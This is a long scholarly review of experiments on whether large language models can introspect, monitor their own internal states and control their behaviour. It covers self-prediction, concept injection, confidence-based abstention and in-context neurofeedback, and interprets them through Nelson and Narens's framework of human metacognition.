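*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a Google Gemini model that correctly estimated from its recent responses that its temperature was "relatively low". When the temperature was high, the model did not report it accurately. The paper counts the successful case as introspection under a "lightweight" definition.

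*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) repeated the temperature test with more prompts and settings. When the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, models often reported a high temperature even if it was low. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than they predicted it from the prompt and the text, and no more accurately than other models did. As *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) summarises the result, the reports followed surface cues that anyone can use. A correct temperature report shows that a model can draw a conclusion from its own writing, which is useful but does not require monitoring.

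### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, showed models prompts such as "Near the summits of Mount" and asked, for example, what the second character of their output would be. A model that would complete this phrase with "Fuji" should answer "u". The models had to reply at once, without writing out the completion or any reasoning.

At first the models did about as well as always guessing the most common reply. The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) them on 30,000 examples of the models' own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4% on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data.

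To test for privileged access, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same facts about the first. GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama 70B correctly 31.8% of the time, while Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time. Llama's accuracy on GPT-4o was 36.6%, compared with GPT-4o's 49.4% on itself. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more examples did not close the gap. The outside model resembles the Observer in the 1990 experiments, except that it had thousands of examples to learn from.

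They also fine-tuned the self-trained GPT-4o on 1,000 responses from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to change its behaviour. None of these examples involved predicting its own behaviour. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it was not just repeating what it had learned about itself earlier.

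The ability was narrow. When asked about longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, models did no better than always guessing the most common reply. They also had no advantage in predicting whether hints or a question such as "Are you sure?" would sway their answers. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time.

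Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out "Fuji" and then taking its second letter, all in a single forward pass. This would explain the trouble with stories, which are too long to simulate that way. It would also make the result weaker evidence of monitoring. If a student silently recalls "Helsinki" before saying that she would know the capital of Finland, she has an advantage over everyone else because the memory is hers. But she has only recalled the answer and used the result, as in any two-step calculation, without needing any information about how the recall was going.

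### The objection from similarity

A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so it might predict itself best for that reason alone. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test that accounts for this similarity, using 21 open models and no fine-tuning.

One study measured each model's preference between two sentences, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log-probabilities the model gave to the sentences. For the prompted measure, the researchers asked the model which sentence was better English and compared the log-probabilities of the possible replies. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its prompted preferences should match its own direct preferences more closely than they match another model's, even if the other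 model is a near-twin that started training from different random weights.

On the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed enough to be informative, a model's prompted preferences matched its own direct preferences no better than its twin's. After accounting for how similar two models were, Song and colleagues found no closer match when the prompted and direct preferences came from the same model. Four sets of 1,000 word-prediction questions, from Wikipedia sentences to random strings of words, gave the same result. The models answered the grammar questions well, so they had understood the questions.

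A model that fails to beat its near-twin on this test may still be using its own state, because two similar models can produce the same answers through separate internal processes. The size of the correlations is more informative. In the grammar experiment they never exceeded 0.25, even within one model, so the prompted answers were only weakly related to the model's own probabilities.

Song and colleagues show how the gap between Llama and GPT-4o could have arisen without introspection, but they don't show that it arose that way. The two teams also tested different abilities, and only Binder and colleagues trained their models heavily first. Similarity between models explains less about the changed GPT-4o, whose predictions matched its new behaviour rather than its old behaviour. The obvious next step would be to repeat Binder and colleagues' experiment with an outside model that is nearly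 identical to the one it predicts.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, have since found a self-advantage without fine-tuning. Their tasks include predicting the *k*-th word of one's own reply and identifying which of five similar questions led to a given answer. Models did better on tasks about their own outputs than other models did, on average, on tasks about those same outputs (*p* = 0.021). Most of the other models came from different families, so the comparison does not answer the objection from similarity.

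### When the input gives the answer away

In some experiments, researchers ask a model about its activations instead of its behaviour. Ji-An and colleagues took short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I hated her when she cried", and sorted them into two groups according to a model's activations. They showed the model labelled examples and asked it to label new ones. The model did much better than chance, and they concluded that it could monitor its activations.

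Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether the task required such monitoring. They trained a simple classifier on the input before any layer of the network had processed it. In one version of the task, this classifier matched or outperformed the model. In another, where the groups came from a probe for unethical actions, they shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The groups then no longer corresponded to anything meaningful in the text, and the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always giving the more common label.

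They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, which asked models about conflicts between a fact they had learned (the capital of France is Paris) and a claim in a text (it is Rome). The models had to say how strongly their activations favoured one or the other. Llama 3 70B chose the right category for the learned answer 46% of the time. A classifier given only the names "France" and "Rome" scored 50%.

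These classifiers serve the same purpose as the general recall rate in the 1986 comparison. They show that the models' success is no evidence of privileged access, but a model may have information that the task didn't require it to use. The shuffled labels also make the test harsh, since people can't report the activity of an arbitrary group of their neurons either.

### Injected concepts

Concept injection avoids this problem by changing the model's internal state without changing the text. Lindsey (2026) tested several of Anthropic's Claude models this way in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", he recorded the model's activations after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the vector to its activations on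 some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything.

A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the concept at the best strength and in the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Injection also did not make it say "yes" more often to unrelated questions.

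Failure was much more common. In one trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model replied that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm. An injected concept can therefore affect the model's wording even when the model doesn't report detecting it.

In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called it an accident. When he injected the "bread" vector into its earlier activations, it tended to accept the word as intentional. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer must have depended partly on those activations.

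In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of coherent trials, but it named the right concept in at most 14% at any layer. When it named a wrong one, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is, and suggest that correct names come from the injection itself, which makes a model more likely to talk about the concept.

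The controls are also a reason for caution about the detection rate. At one setting, injection made Qwen claim to feel that it had hands in 29% of coherent trials, and agree that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow in 16%. It said yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so some real effect remains. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to report an injection in a *different* model as in itself.

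### Noticing a change and knowing its cause

Singh and colleagues tested whether models can tell an injection from other anomalies. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept, but nobody changes its activations directly. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both shown Lindsey's basic result, often described these trials as injections too. When the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as a third option, neither model could reliably tell injections from manipulated prompts. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be responding to anything irregular.

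This undermines the claim that models recognise interventions as such, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that their activations inform their reports. A prompt about an obsession also changes a model's activations, so a monitor that detected the change but not its cause would make this mistake. Singh and colleagues accept that a real monitor might be unable to identify the source of its states. The text in the injection trials also contains nothing odd, so the information must have come from the activations.

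Singh and colleagues also distinguish privileged access from *second-order computation*, in which a report comes from a representation that is about another representation. Every calculation in a language model uses its internal states, even classifying a film review as negative, which nobody would call introspection. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very reliable, and no outsider reading the text could match it, but it would not represent the state as a state. In their view, Binder and colleagues' self-simulation could likewise give privileged access without second-order computation.

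In the 1990 framework's terms, the rule receives information from the object level, as Principle 3 requires of monitoring, but has almost nothing that could serve as Principle 2's model of that level. Concept injection supports a similarly limited claim, that in some models, some of the time, a change in the activations reaches the report by a route other than the text.

Kumaran and colleagues found similar evidence about confidence when they swapped activations at the line break. The swapped activations came from ordinary trials, so it is less likely that the model was reacting to unusual activations.

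### Training a model to report its activations

If models can't monitor much by default, perhaps they can learn. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report simple internal quantities, such as how active one neuron was at a particular token. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reports correlated strongly with the true values on new text. The researchers then replaced the neuron's value while the model was running. For neurons in later layers, at positions before the end of the text, the reports were now unrelated to the value.

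They call this "causal bypass". The models had learned to predict the neuron's value from other information that usually goes with it. Tang and colleagues largely fixed the problem by also training the models on replaced values, so that they could get the right answer only from the neuron itself. The skill then carried over to new positions in the text, but not to neurons or layers left out of training.

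They count a report as faithful only if it is accurate for both natural and replaced values. A model that succeeds only on natural values is producing its report without using the state, and one that succeeds only on replaced values is probably detecting anomalies. Concept injection tests only replaced values, while Binder and colleagues' main experiment tests only natural ones.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for signs of a faithful report in the network itself. They trained a model to make choices for invented characters, such as a Gregor Samsa with particular tastes in washing machines, but never trained it to describe those tastes. The correlation between the weights it reported giving to features such as noise and price and the weights implied by its choices rose from 0.25 early in training to 0.83 later. Choosing and reporting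 relied on more similar parts of the network in models built on the later version than in those built on the early one, with similarity scores of 0.34 and 0.08. This suggests the accurate reports and the choices had a common cause. But the tastes are a lasting product of training, so the model could report them correctly without any information about its current state.

### Reports that matter without privileged access

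The 1990 definition of monitoring does not require privileged access. A thermostat monitors a room even though anyone can read a thermometer. Comparing a model's reports about itself with an outsider's judgments helps show where the reports come from, but it can miss real monitoring when the public evidence is just as good.

Nelson and Narens's point that people act even on distorted reports applies here too. A recall table may predict a student's results better than she can, but without it she has only her own feeling to go by. Koriat and Goldsmith found that when people could choose which answers to give, their choices had an average correlation of 0.95 or more with their confidence. They relied heavily on their confidence even when it was a very poor guide to whether they were right.

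A language model might estimate, from the wording of a medical question, that it will probably get the answer wrong, and look it up instead. An outside classifier might make the same estimate equally well, and the model's answers would still improve, so the improvement doesn't show that the model is monitoring itself. Suppose further training gave the model the missing fact, but it kept looking up the answer because the question still sounded hard. It would be relying on the question's wording rather than on what it knows, much as a driver might estimate the remaining fuel from the miles driven instead of reading the gauge.

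## What counts as control, and whether language models exercise it

Nelson and Narens define control as making an object-level process start, continue, stop or work differently. They treat monitoring and control as logically independent, so researchers need separate evidence for each. A model that looks up an answer because the question sounds hard has changed what it does next, even if the monitoring behind the change is poor. Liu and colleagues define control more narrowly, as planning, choosing strategies and re-allocating effort on the basis of monitoring. A program that rewrites every answer, good or bad, exercises control under Nelson and Narens's 1990 definition but not under Liu and colleagues'.

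### More than an on–off switch

In their 1994 chapter, Nelson and Narens used a thermostat to explain how broadly they defined control. A thermostat only turns the furnace on and off, but a meta level may also change how the object level works. A student who stops trying to recall the capital of Finland turns her search off. If she instead starts going through the alphabet to find the first letter, she changes how she searches.

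Nelson and Narens also required the meta level to operate at the same time as the object level. A student trying to recall the capital of Finland can change how she searches her memory while she is still searching. An examiner who marks her paper a week later may learn a lot about how she searches, and may advise her to do it differently next time, but can't change a search that is already over.

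The meaning of "at the same time" is less clear for a language model. Within a forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a signal that forms late in the pass can affect only the remaining layers and the passes for later tokens. A model writing out a long solution can therefore exercise control during the task, for example by abandoning one method and trying another. It has much less room to do so when the whole answer is one token.

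Many systems that people call metacognitive act only after producing an answer. In the error-correction experiment, Gemma judged each answer after finishing it, so the judgment could affect the second attempt but not the first. For any such result, it helps to ask whether the signal only withholds an output, leads to a new input, or changes the processing itself, and whether it does so while the task is still under way.

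### How people divide their study time

Much of the human research on control concerns studying. According to the *discrepancy-reduction* account, a learner compares how well she knows an item with how well she wants to know it, and keeps studying until the gap closes. This is the stopping rule from the 1990 chapter. It predicts that she will spend the most time on the items furthest from her target, and in many experiments people do. This can waste time. In 1988, Nelson and Leonesio described a "labor-in-vain effect", in which a lot of extra study time brought little or no gain in recall.

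Janet Metcalfe and Nate Kornell proposed an alternative to discrepancy reduction in *A Region of Proximal Learning Model of Study Time Allocation* (2005). In their model, a learner skips what she already knows, starts with the items she is closest to learning, and leaves the hardest until last. She stays with an item until she feels she has stopped making progress. With ten minutes left before the exam, she would study Helsinki, which she nearly knows, whereas a learner following discrepancy reduction would study Ouagadougou. When Metcalfe tested people on Spanish vocabulary, those with little time chose the easier words among those they didn't know, and they moved on to harder ones when they had more time. People who already knew some Spanish chose harder words than beginners did.

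Both accounts assume that people control their studying by what they think they know, but the accounts disagree about which action a given judgment leads to. "I don't know Ouagadougou at all" is a reason to study it on one account and to skip it on the other. A language model that spends very few tokens on the hardest problems may therefore be controlling its effort well, if its budget is small and the problems are beyond it. Metcalfe and Kornell's rule of stopping when progress stalls also shows why simultaneous operation matters, since following it requires people to track their progress while they study.

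### Answering or abstaining

The best-developed experiment on control in language models concerns a simpler decision, which is whether to answer at all. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave 1,000 factual questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. Each question had four options. One asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 and offered Linus Pauling, Michael Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. (They also tried Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions.)

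In Phase 1, the models had to pick one of the four options. The researchers measured confidence in two ways. *Calibrated confidence* is the probability a model gave to its chosen option, adjusted to match actual accuracy using a fit on 1,000 other questions. *Verbal confidence* is a rating on a ten-step scale, which the researchers requested separately after showing the model its own answer. The verbal ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 across the models, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for calibrated confidence.

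Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, for abstaining. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", though every question had a correct option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It got 69.1% of the rest right, up from 63.7% on the full set, a fairly small improvement given that it abstained on more than half the questions.

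Because the confidence measures came from Phase 1, before the models had any chance to abstain, Kumaran and colleagues could use them to predict Phase 2. They fitted a logistic model:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty.

"Difficulty" here is the share of 20 runs in which GPT-4o got the question right with the options in different orders, so a high value means an easy question. For Gemma, the fitted values of β₀, β_C and β_D were 2.69, −5.58 and −0.84. On a question of average difficulty (0.66), the formula gives Gemma a 61% chance of abstaining if its Phase 1 confidence was 30%, and a 23% chance if it was 60%. The chance of abstaining is 50% at a confidence of 38%.

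For GPT-4o, confidence had about ten times as large an effect on abstention as difficulty, the wording of the question, or how easily a search could find relevant text on Wikipedia. Difficulty plays much the same part here as the general recall rate did in the 1986 comparison. The recall rate predicted correct answers better than people's own feelings did, but a model's own confidence predicts its abstentions far better than difficulty does. Confidence still leaves many abstentions unpredicted. Alone, it gave a pseudo-R² of 0.11 for GPT-4o, where 0 means no improvement over using the average abstention rate. Verbal confidence improved the prediction for all four models even after controlling for calibrated confidence, although it was worse at predicting correct answers.

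### Changing the rule

Phase 4 kept the same questions but changed the rule for abstaining. The prompt told the models to choose an answer, silently judge the chance that it was correct, and give it only if that chance was above a threshold. The researchers varied the threshold from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. A model that followed this instruction exactly and was 80% confident in its answer would switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold reached 80%.

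| Model | Share of questions it declined in Phase 2 | Confidence at which it declined half the time in Phase 2 | Threshold at which it declined half the time in Phase 4 when 80% confident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 38% | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 68% | 67% |

(The 77% for GPT-4o is hard to square with the coefficients for its confidence-only model, which imply about 56%.)

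Higher thresholds produced more abstention, and Phase 1 confidence still predicted which questions a model would decline. At 80% confidence, all four models were more cautious than the instruction required. DeepSeek came close to the ideal, while GPT-4o would decline half the time at a threshold of only 46%. With the original wording, Gemma hardly abstained until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%, so whether Gemma showed this kind of control depended a good deal on the wording.

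This closely matches the student's output threshold in the 1990 chapter, which marijuana and high altitude seemed to change. In Phase 4, the experimenters change the threshold with a number in the prompt.

By the thermostat standard, abstention is at most a switch. A network does essentially the same calculation whether it then prints "2" to answer or "5" to abstain, so abstaining stops an output without stopping the work that led to it. The model decides whether to abstain in the same forward pass in which it chooses among the options, which loosely satisfies the requirement of simultaneous operation. The one hint of something more is that, in all four models, the relative probabilities of the four real options changed more between Phases 1 and 2 when the model went on to abstain than when it answered. Kumaran and colleagues take this as a sign that the model reassesses the options when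 its confidence is low. But any change of prompt probably shifts weak preferences more easily than strong ones, so I would expect the same pattern without reassessment.

### Steering towards confidence, or away from abstaining

In Phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues tested whether changing Gemma's confidence directly would change how often it abstained. They recorded Gemma's activations at the last token of the Phase 2 prompt, just before it answers. They averaged these over 25 high-confidence trials and subtracted the average for 25 low-confidence trials. They then added or subtracted the resulting vector while Gemma worked on 500 other questions. Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. At the strongest settings, averaged over layers 30–40, steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5% and steering towards high confidence cut it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions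 Gemma did answer was 59.2% with low-confidence steering and 53.7% with high-confidence steering.

A mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate quantity, then compared two ways steering might work. It might shift confidence from the abstention option to the real options, or it might change the rule for abstaining, so that Gemma abstains less often at the same level of confidence. The shift in confidence accounted for an estimated 67% of the effect and the change of rule for 26%, and Kumaran and colleagues conclude that steering works mainly through confidence.

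The problem is that they ranked trials by confidence using the probability of the best real option minus the probability of abstaining. These probabilities averaged 0.64 and 0.12 in the high-confidence group, and 0.29 and 0.27 in the low-confidence group. Gemma had therefore also come closer to abstaining in the low-confidence trials, so the vector may partly represent a tendency to choose "5", the option to abstain. Adding such a tendency would increase abstention even if Gemma's estimate of its chance of being right stayed the same.

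The mediation analysis cannot settle this because it uses the same margin. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the margin fell below zero. Measuring a shift in the margin is therefore almost the same as measuring the decision on a finer scale. A vector that did nothing except make Gemma more likely to print "5" would still have appeared in the analysis as a large shift in "confidence".

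Kumaran and colleagues justify their choice by arguing that steering vectors should come from the setting in which researchers will use them, and that only in Phase 2 is confidence "embedded within the active decision policy". They also used only trials that Gemma had answered correctly, so the vector does not contrast answering with abstaining, or right with wrong. But the overlap remains, since the margin still separates firm answers from near-abstentions. Their supplementary analysis adds to the worry, because activations at the same position in Phase 1 predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.77 even after they controlled for both measures of confidence. Those activations therefore contain information related to abstaining that neither measure captures, and they leave open what it is.

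Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, ran a cleaner test on the newer Gemma 4 by taking the vector from a setting with no option to abstain. The model answered a question and rated its confidence before the prompts mentioned abstaining. Later it was shown its answer again and decided whether to give it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". Steering along a direction specific to verbal confidence still changed how often the model abstained, so the effect does not depend on building the vector from trials with an abstention option.

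However, the same study casts doubt on what verbal confidence measures. In 46 comparisons across eight models, the ratings were better at predicting whether a model would stand by its answer than whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Calibrated log-probabilities showed no such gap. In Gemma 4, activations just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66. For the four models that did not reason at length, Kumaran then removed the part of verbal confidence shared with log-probability. The remainder still predicted abstention (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence reflects a readiness to commit more than an estimate of being right.

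If that is so, the steering result means that a readiness to commit leads to commitment, which is not very surprising. But the data also fit a model that is persistently wrong about what it knows. A student who is sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia will rate that answer highly and stand by it. Her confidence predicts what she does rather than whether she is right, but it is still a judgment about her answer, and Nelson and Narens expected such judgments to be distorted. In either case, the decision in this experiment comes after the answer is complete and affects only whether the user sees it.

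### Moving one's own activations

Neurofeedback experiments get closer to changing the object-level process itself. In a typical human version, a scanner measures a person's brain activity, and a computer turns it into a score, which it shows as a circle on a screen. The person is asked to make the circle larger but isn't told what kind of brain activity makes it grow, so they have to learn by trial and error.

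Ji-An and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted this to language models, using a probe instead of the scanner. Their reporting task, in which models labelled sentences according to their own activations, was discussed earlier, along with Singh and colleagues' objections. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) added a causal check to a similar task. When the experimenters changed a model's internal state, its reports changed too. That bears on monitoring, but a model that reports a state without changing it is not exercising control over it.

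In the control task, a model was given sentences with labels computed from its activations and then had to write a new sentence to match a given label. Its activations moved in the required direction. It needed only the examples in its prompt, whereas human neurofeedback usually takes hours or days.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* points out an easier way to succeed at this. If the sentences with label 1 are about helping people in need, the model can write another sentence about kindness, and the words will produce the required activations. This takes no special control over its activations, just as a person needs no special control over her heart to raise her heart rate by running upstairs.

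In one version of the experiment, Ji-An and colleagues replaced the model's reply with a fixed sentence, and the activations still shifted. *In-Context Neurofeedback* objects that the model may have been planning a kind sentence, and that traces of the plan may remain while it processes the replacement. This is a good objection to the claim that the model has privileged access to its activations, because anyone who read the examples could work out what to plan. It is a weaker objection to the claim of control, because the plan would still have changed how the model processed the replacement.

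### A test that requires privileged access

*In-Context Neurofeedback*, published in September 2026, removes the helpful examples. The prompt presents a "score maximization game" but requires the model to reply with the same sentence every time. After each reply, the model sees a score from 0 to 100 from a probe for positive sentiment, moral acceptability or truth, but it is never told what the score measures. The score rewards one end of the probe's scale in some sessions, the opposite end in others, and is random in the rest. Each session has 50 rounds of feedback.

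The researchers tested two Llama and two Qwen models at five depths in the network. They measured success by the probe's output and by asking the model to classify the sentence, for instance as positive or negative. Of the 120 comparisons, 45 showed a significant difference in the right direction after correction for multiple tests. Sentiment accounted for 24 of these. Qwen3-8B showed such a difference in 19 of its 30 comparisons, and the larger Qwen3-32B in 6 of 30. All the effects were small, with standardised differences below 0.5. On sentiment, the probe's output rose over the session regardless of what the score rewarded, so most of the movement was unrelated to the feedback.

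The paper concludes that the models have no reliable control of this kind. Forty-five significant results are still too many to attribute to chance, but the models did not always repeat the sentence exactly (average compliance was 93.7%), so some of the effect could have come from differences in the text.

The following month, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) addressed both possibilities in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*. In their first experiment, models wrote their own sentences and were scored on one of 42 measurements of their activations, most of which had no obvious connection with the meaning of the text. By the twentieth turn, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own score by 24 points more than in sessions with random feedback, and Qwen3.5-27B by 11. But these two models did about as well when they wrote sentences to move the scores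 of *other* models. They had learned from the feedback which sentences worked, and they had no detectable advantage when the activations were their own.

In the second experiment, Baldelli and colleagues inserted the same sentence as the model's reply at every turn, so the model generated nothing. Sessions with the same sentence and instruction differed only in the scores displayed. Over 30 turns, three of ten models moved their activations in the instructed direction. The gap between sessions with instructions to raise the score and those with instructions to lower it was 1.8 points in Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 in Gemma-4-31B. For the other seven models, it was within 0.2 points of zero. Even the largest gap is tiny on this scale, where 100 points separate the 1st and 99th percentiles of a reference set of sentences. Explaining how the score worked made no difference to the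 two Qwen models' results.

This small effect differs in kind from abstention. The model still replies in the same words, but the network processes the sentence differently during the task. The experimenters' probe does the monitoring by reading the activations and giving the model the resulting scores as new input. The model's only part in the loop is to turn a score into a change of activity. Baldelli and colleagues do not know how it does this. They also cannot rule out that random scores affect a model differently depending on whether it is trying to raise or lower the score, which could produce a small gap without control.

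Models do better when they are told what to think about. Lindsey found that a model copying an unrelated sentence could shift its activations towards a word it had been told to think about. Kowalski and colleagues, whose results Baldelli and colleagues summarise, found this in almost every model they tested. Asking a model *not* to think about a concept only brought the concept back to the level it would have had if nobody had mentioned it. Here, too, the processing changes during the copying, but the user's instruction triggers the change, and the model need not have monitored anything.

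## Telling a lack of monitoring from a lack of control

In 1988, Nelson and Leonesio told students to keep studying each item until they were sure they would recall it on the test, but the students recalled 49% of the items. They may have misjudged how well they had learned them, which would be a failure of monitoring. Or they may have been able to tell that they hadn't learned them and stopped anyway, because they were bored or in a hurry to leave, which would be a failure of control.

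The score is consistent with either explanation. An experimenter could help distinguish them by asking each student, when she sets an item aside, how likely she is to recall it later. If a student recalls 49% of the items after predicting 95% on average, she misjudged her learning, but if she predicted 50%, she judged it accurately and ignored the instruction.

The indirect evidence points mostly to misjudgment. Nelson and Narens suspected that students sometimes judge what is still in short-term memory. *Testing facilitates the regulation of subsequent study time* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2014) describes a related "foresight bias", an illusion of competence that arises when information is present during study but absent at the test. A student who sees "Finland – Helsinki" on the page may feel that she knows it, but on the exam she will see only "Finland".

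Learners also have some control over their studying. When Nelson and Leonesio stressed accuracy instead of speed, participants spent up to ten seconds longer per item, mainly on the difficult ones. Tullis and Benjamin (2011), in *On the effectiveness of self-paced learning*, found that people who chose how long to study each word did better on a later recognition test than people who could not, even when both groups had the same total time. But neither result shows what the students in the 1988 experiment believed when they stopped studying.

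### Three models that never withdraw an answer

Language models raise the same problem. Suppose that three models each answer 100 questions, get 70 right, and can then withdraw any answer.

The *flat* model is 80% confident in everything. The *responsive* model is 90% confident when it is right and 60% confident when it is wrong. Both withdraw an answer if their confidence in it is below a threshold. The *unresponsive* model has the same confidence as the responsive one but keeps every answer, whatever the threshold.

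| Threshold | Withdrawn by the flat model | Withdrawn by the responsive model | Withdrawn by the unresponsive model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0 | 30, all wrong | 0 |
| 85% | 100 | 30, all wrong | 0 |

With the threshold at 50%, the three models behave identically. Their average confidence is also nearly the same, at 80% for the flat model and 81% for the other two. Raising the threshold to 70% distinguishes the responsive model, which withdraws its 30 wrong answers and keeps the 70 right ones. The flat and unresponsive models still behave identically until the threshold passes 80%, when the flat model withdraws all its answers.

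Each model needs a different fix. The responsive model needs only a higher threshold. The unresponsive model already has a useful signal but needs a way to act on it. No threshold will help the flat model, because any threshold would either keep all its answers or withdraw them all.

### Letting people withhold answers

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, developed a way to measure monitoring and control separately in people. They gave 71 students 60 general-knowledge questions. The students first had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and estimate the chance that each answer was right. They then answered the same questions again, but could leave blanks. A right answer earned one shekel. A wrong answer cost some students one shekel and others ten.

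The payoffs determine the best threshold for answering. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one loses λ and a blank scores 0, then an answer with a chance *c* of being right scores *c* − λ(1 − *c*) on average. Answering is therefore better than leaving a blank when *c* is above λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for the small penalty and 91% for the large one.

Koriat and Goldsmith used the compulsory answers to measure how well students' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Gamma was 0.87 for students who had to recall the answers and 0.68 for those who chose from five options. In the optional answers, the students' decisions followed their confidence closely, with a gamma of 0.97 for recall and 0.93 for multiple choice. Koriat and Goldsmith also estimated the confidence threshold that best fitted each student's decisions. It averaged 61% with the small penalty and 84% with the large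 one, and a simple cut-off accounted for 92% of all decisions.

In a second experiment, they made monitoring worse on purpose. Thirty students answered ordinary questions mixed with "deceptive" ones, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", which tend to make people confident in a wrong answer.

| | Ordinary questions | Deceptive questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gamma between confidence and being right | 0.90 | 0.26 |
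| Gamma between confidence and choosing to answer | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Estimated threshold | 68% | 63% |
| Accuracy when they had to answer | 28% | 12% |
| Accuracy of the answers they chose to give | 75% | 21% |

On the deceptive questions, the students acted on their confidence almost as consistently as before, with a similar threshold, but their confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. So their monitoring had failed, while their control still worked. The deceptive questions were also harder, so Koriat and Goldsmith assembled another set from ordinary and very difficult questions, on which accuracy was just as low (11%) when students had to answer everything. When students could leave blanks, their accuracy on this set rose to 63%, so difficulty did not explain the poor result on the deceptive questions.

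The method works poorly for a person who resembles the flat model. Koriat and Goldsmith discuss someone who gives every answer a 50% chance of being correct. Since her confidence never varies, nobody can measure how closely her decisions follow it from one question to the next. An experimenter would have to change the payoffs and see whether she switched from answering everything to answering nothing.

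Researchers have disagreed about which statistics to use. *No Special K!* (2007) uses signal detection theory instead, on questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. But it also varies the penalty for errors, which the worked example shows is necessary.

### Twenty models and the withdraw delta

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* adapts Koriat and Goldsmith's method to language models. It has 524 questions in six areas, including learning, attention and social reasoning. For most questions, the model answers and is then asked whether it would keep or withdraw the answer and whether it would bet on being right. The main measure is the *withdraw delta*, the percentage of wrong answers the model withdraws minus the percentage of right answers it withdraws.

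Twenty models took the test, and 14 of them fitted one of three profiles.

| Profile | Criterion | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blanket confidence | Keeps at least 95% of answers | 5 (four Gemini models and Qwen 80B Think) |
| Blanket withdrawal | Keeps at most 10% of answers | 1 (DeepSeek R1) |
| Selective sensitivity | Withdraw delta of at least 15 points | 8 (including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) |

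Accurate models were often poor at choosing what to withdraw. Excluding DeepSeek R1, GLM-5 ranked first for accuracy but ninth for withdraw delta, while Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked thirteenth for accuracy and second for withdraw delta.

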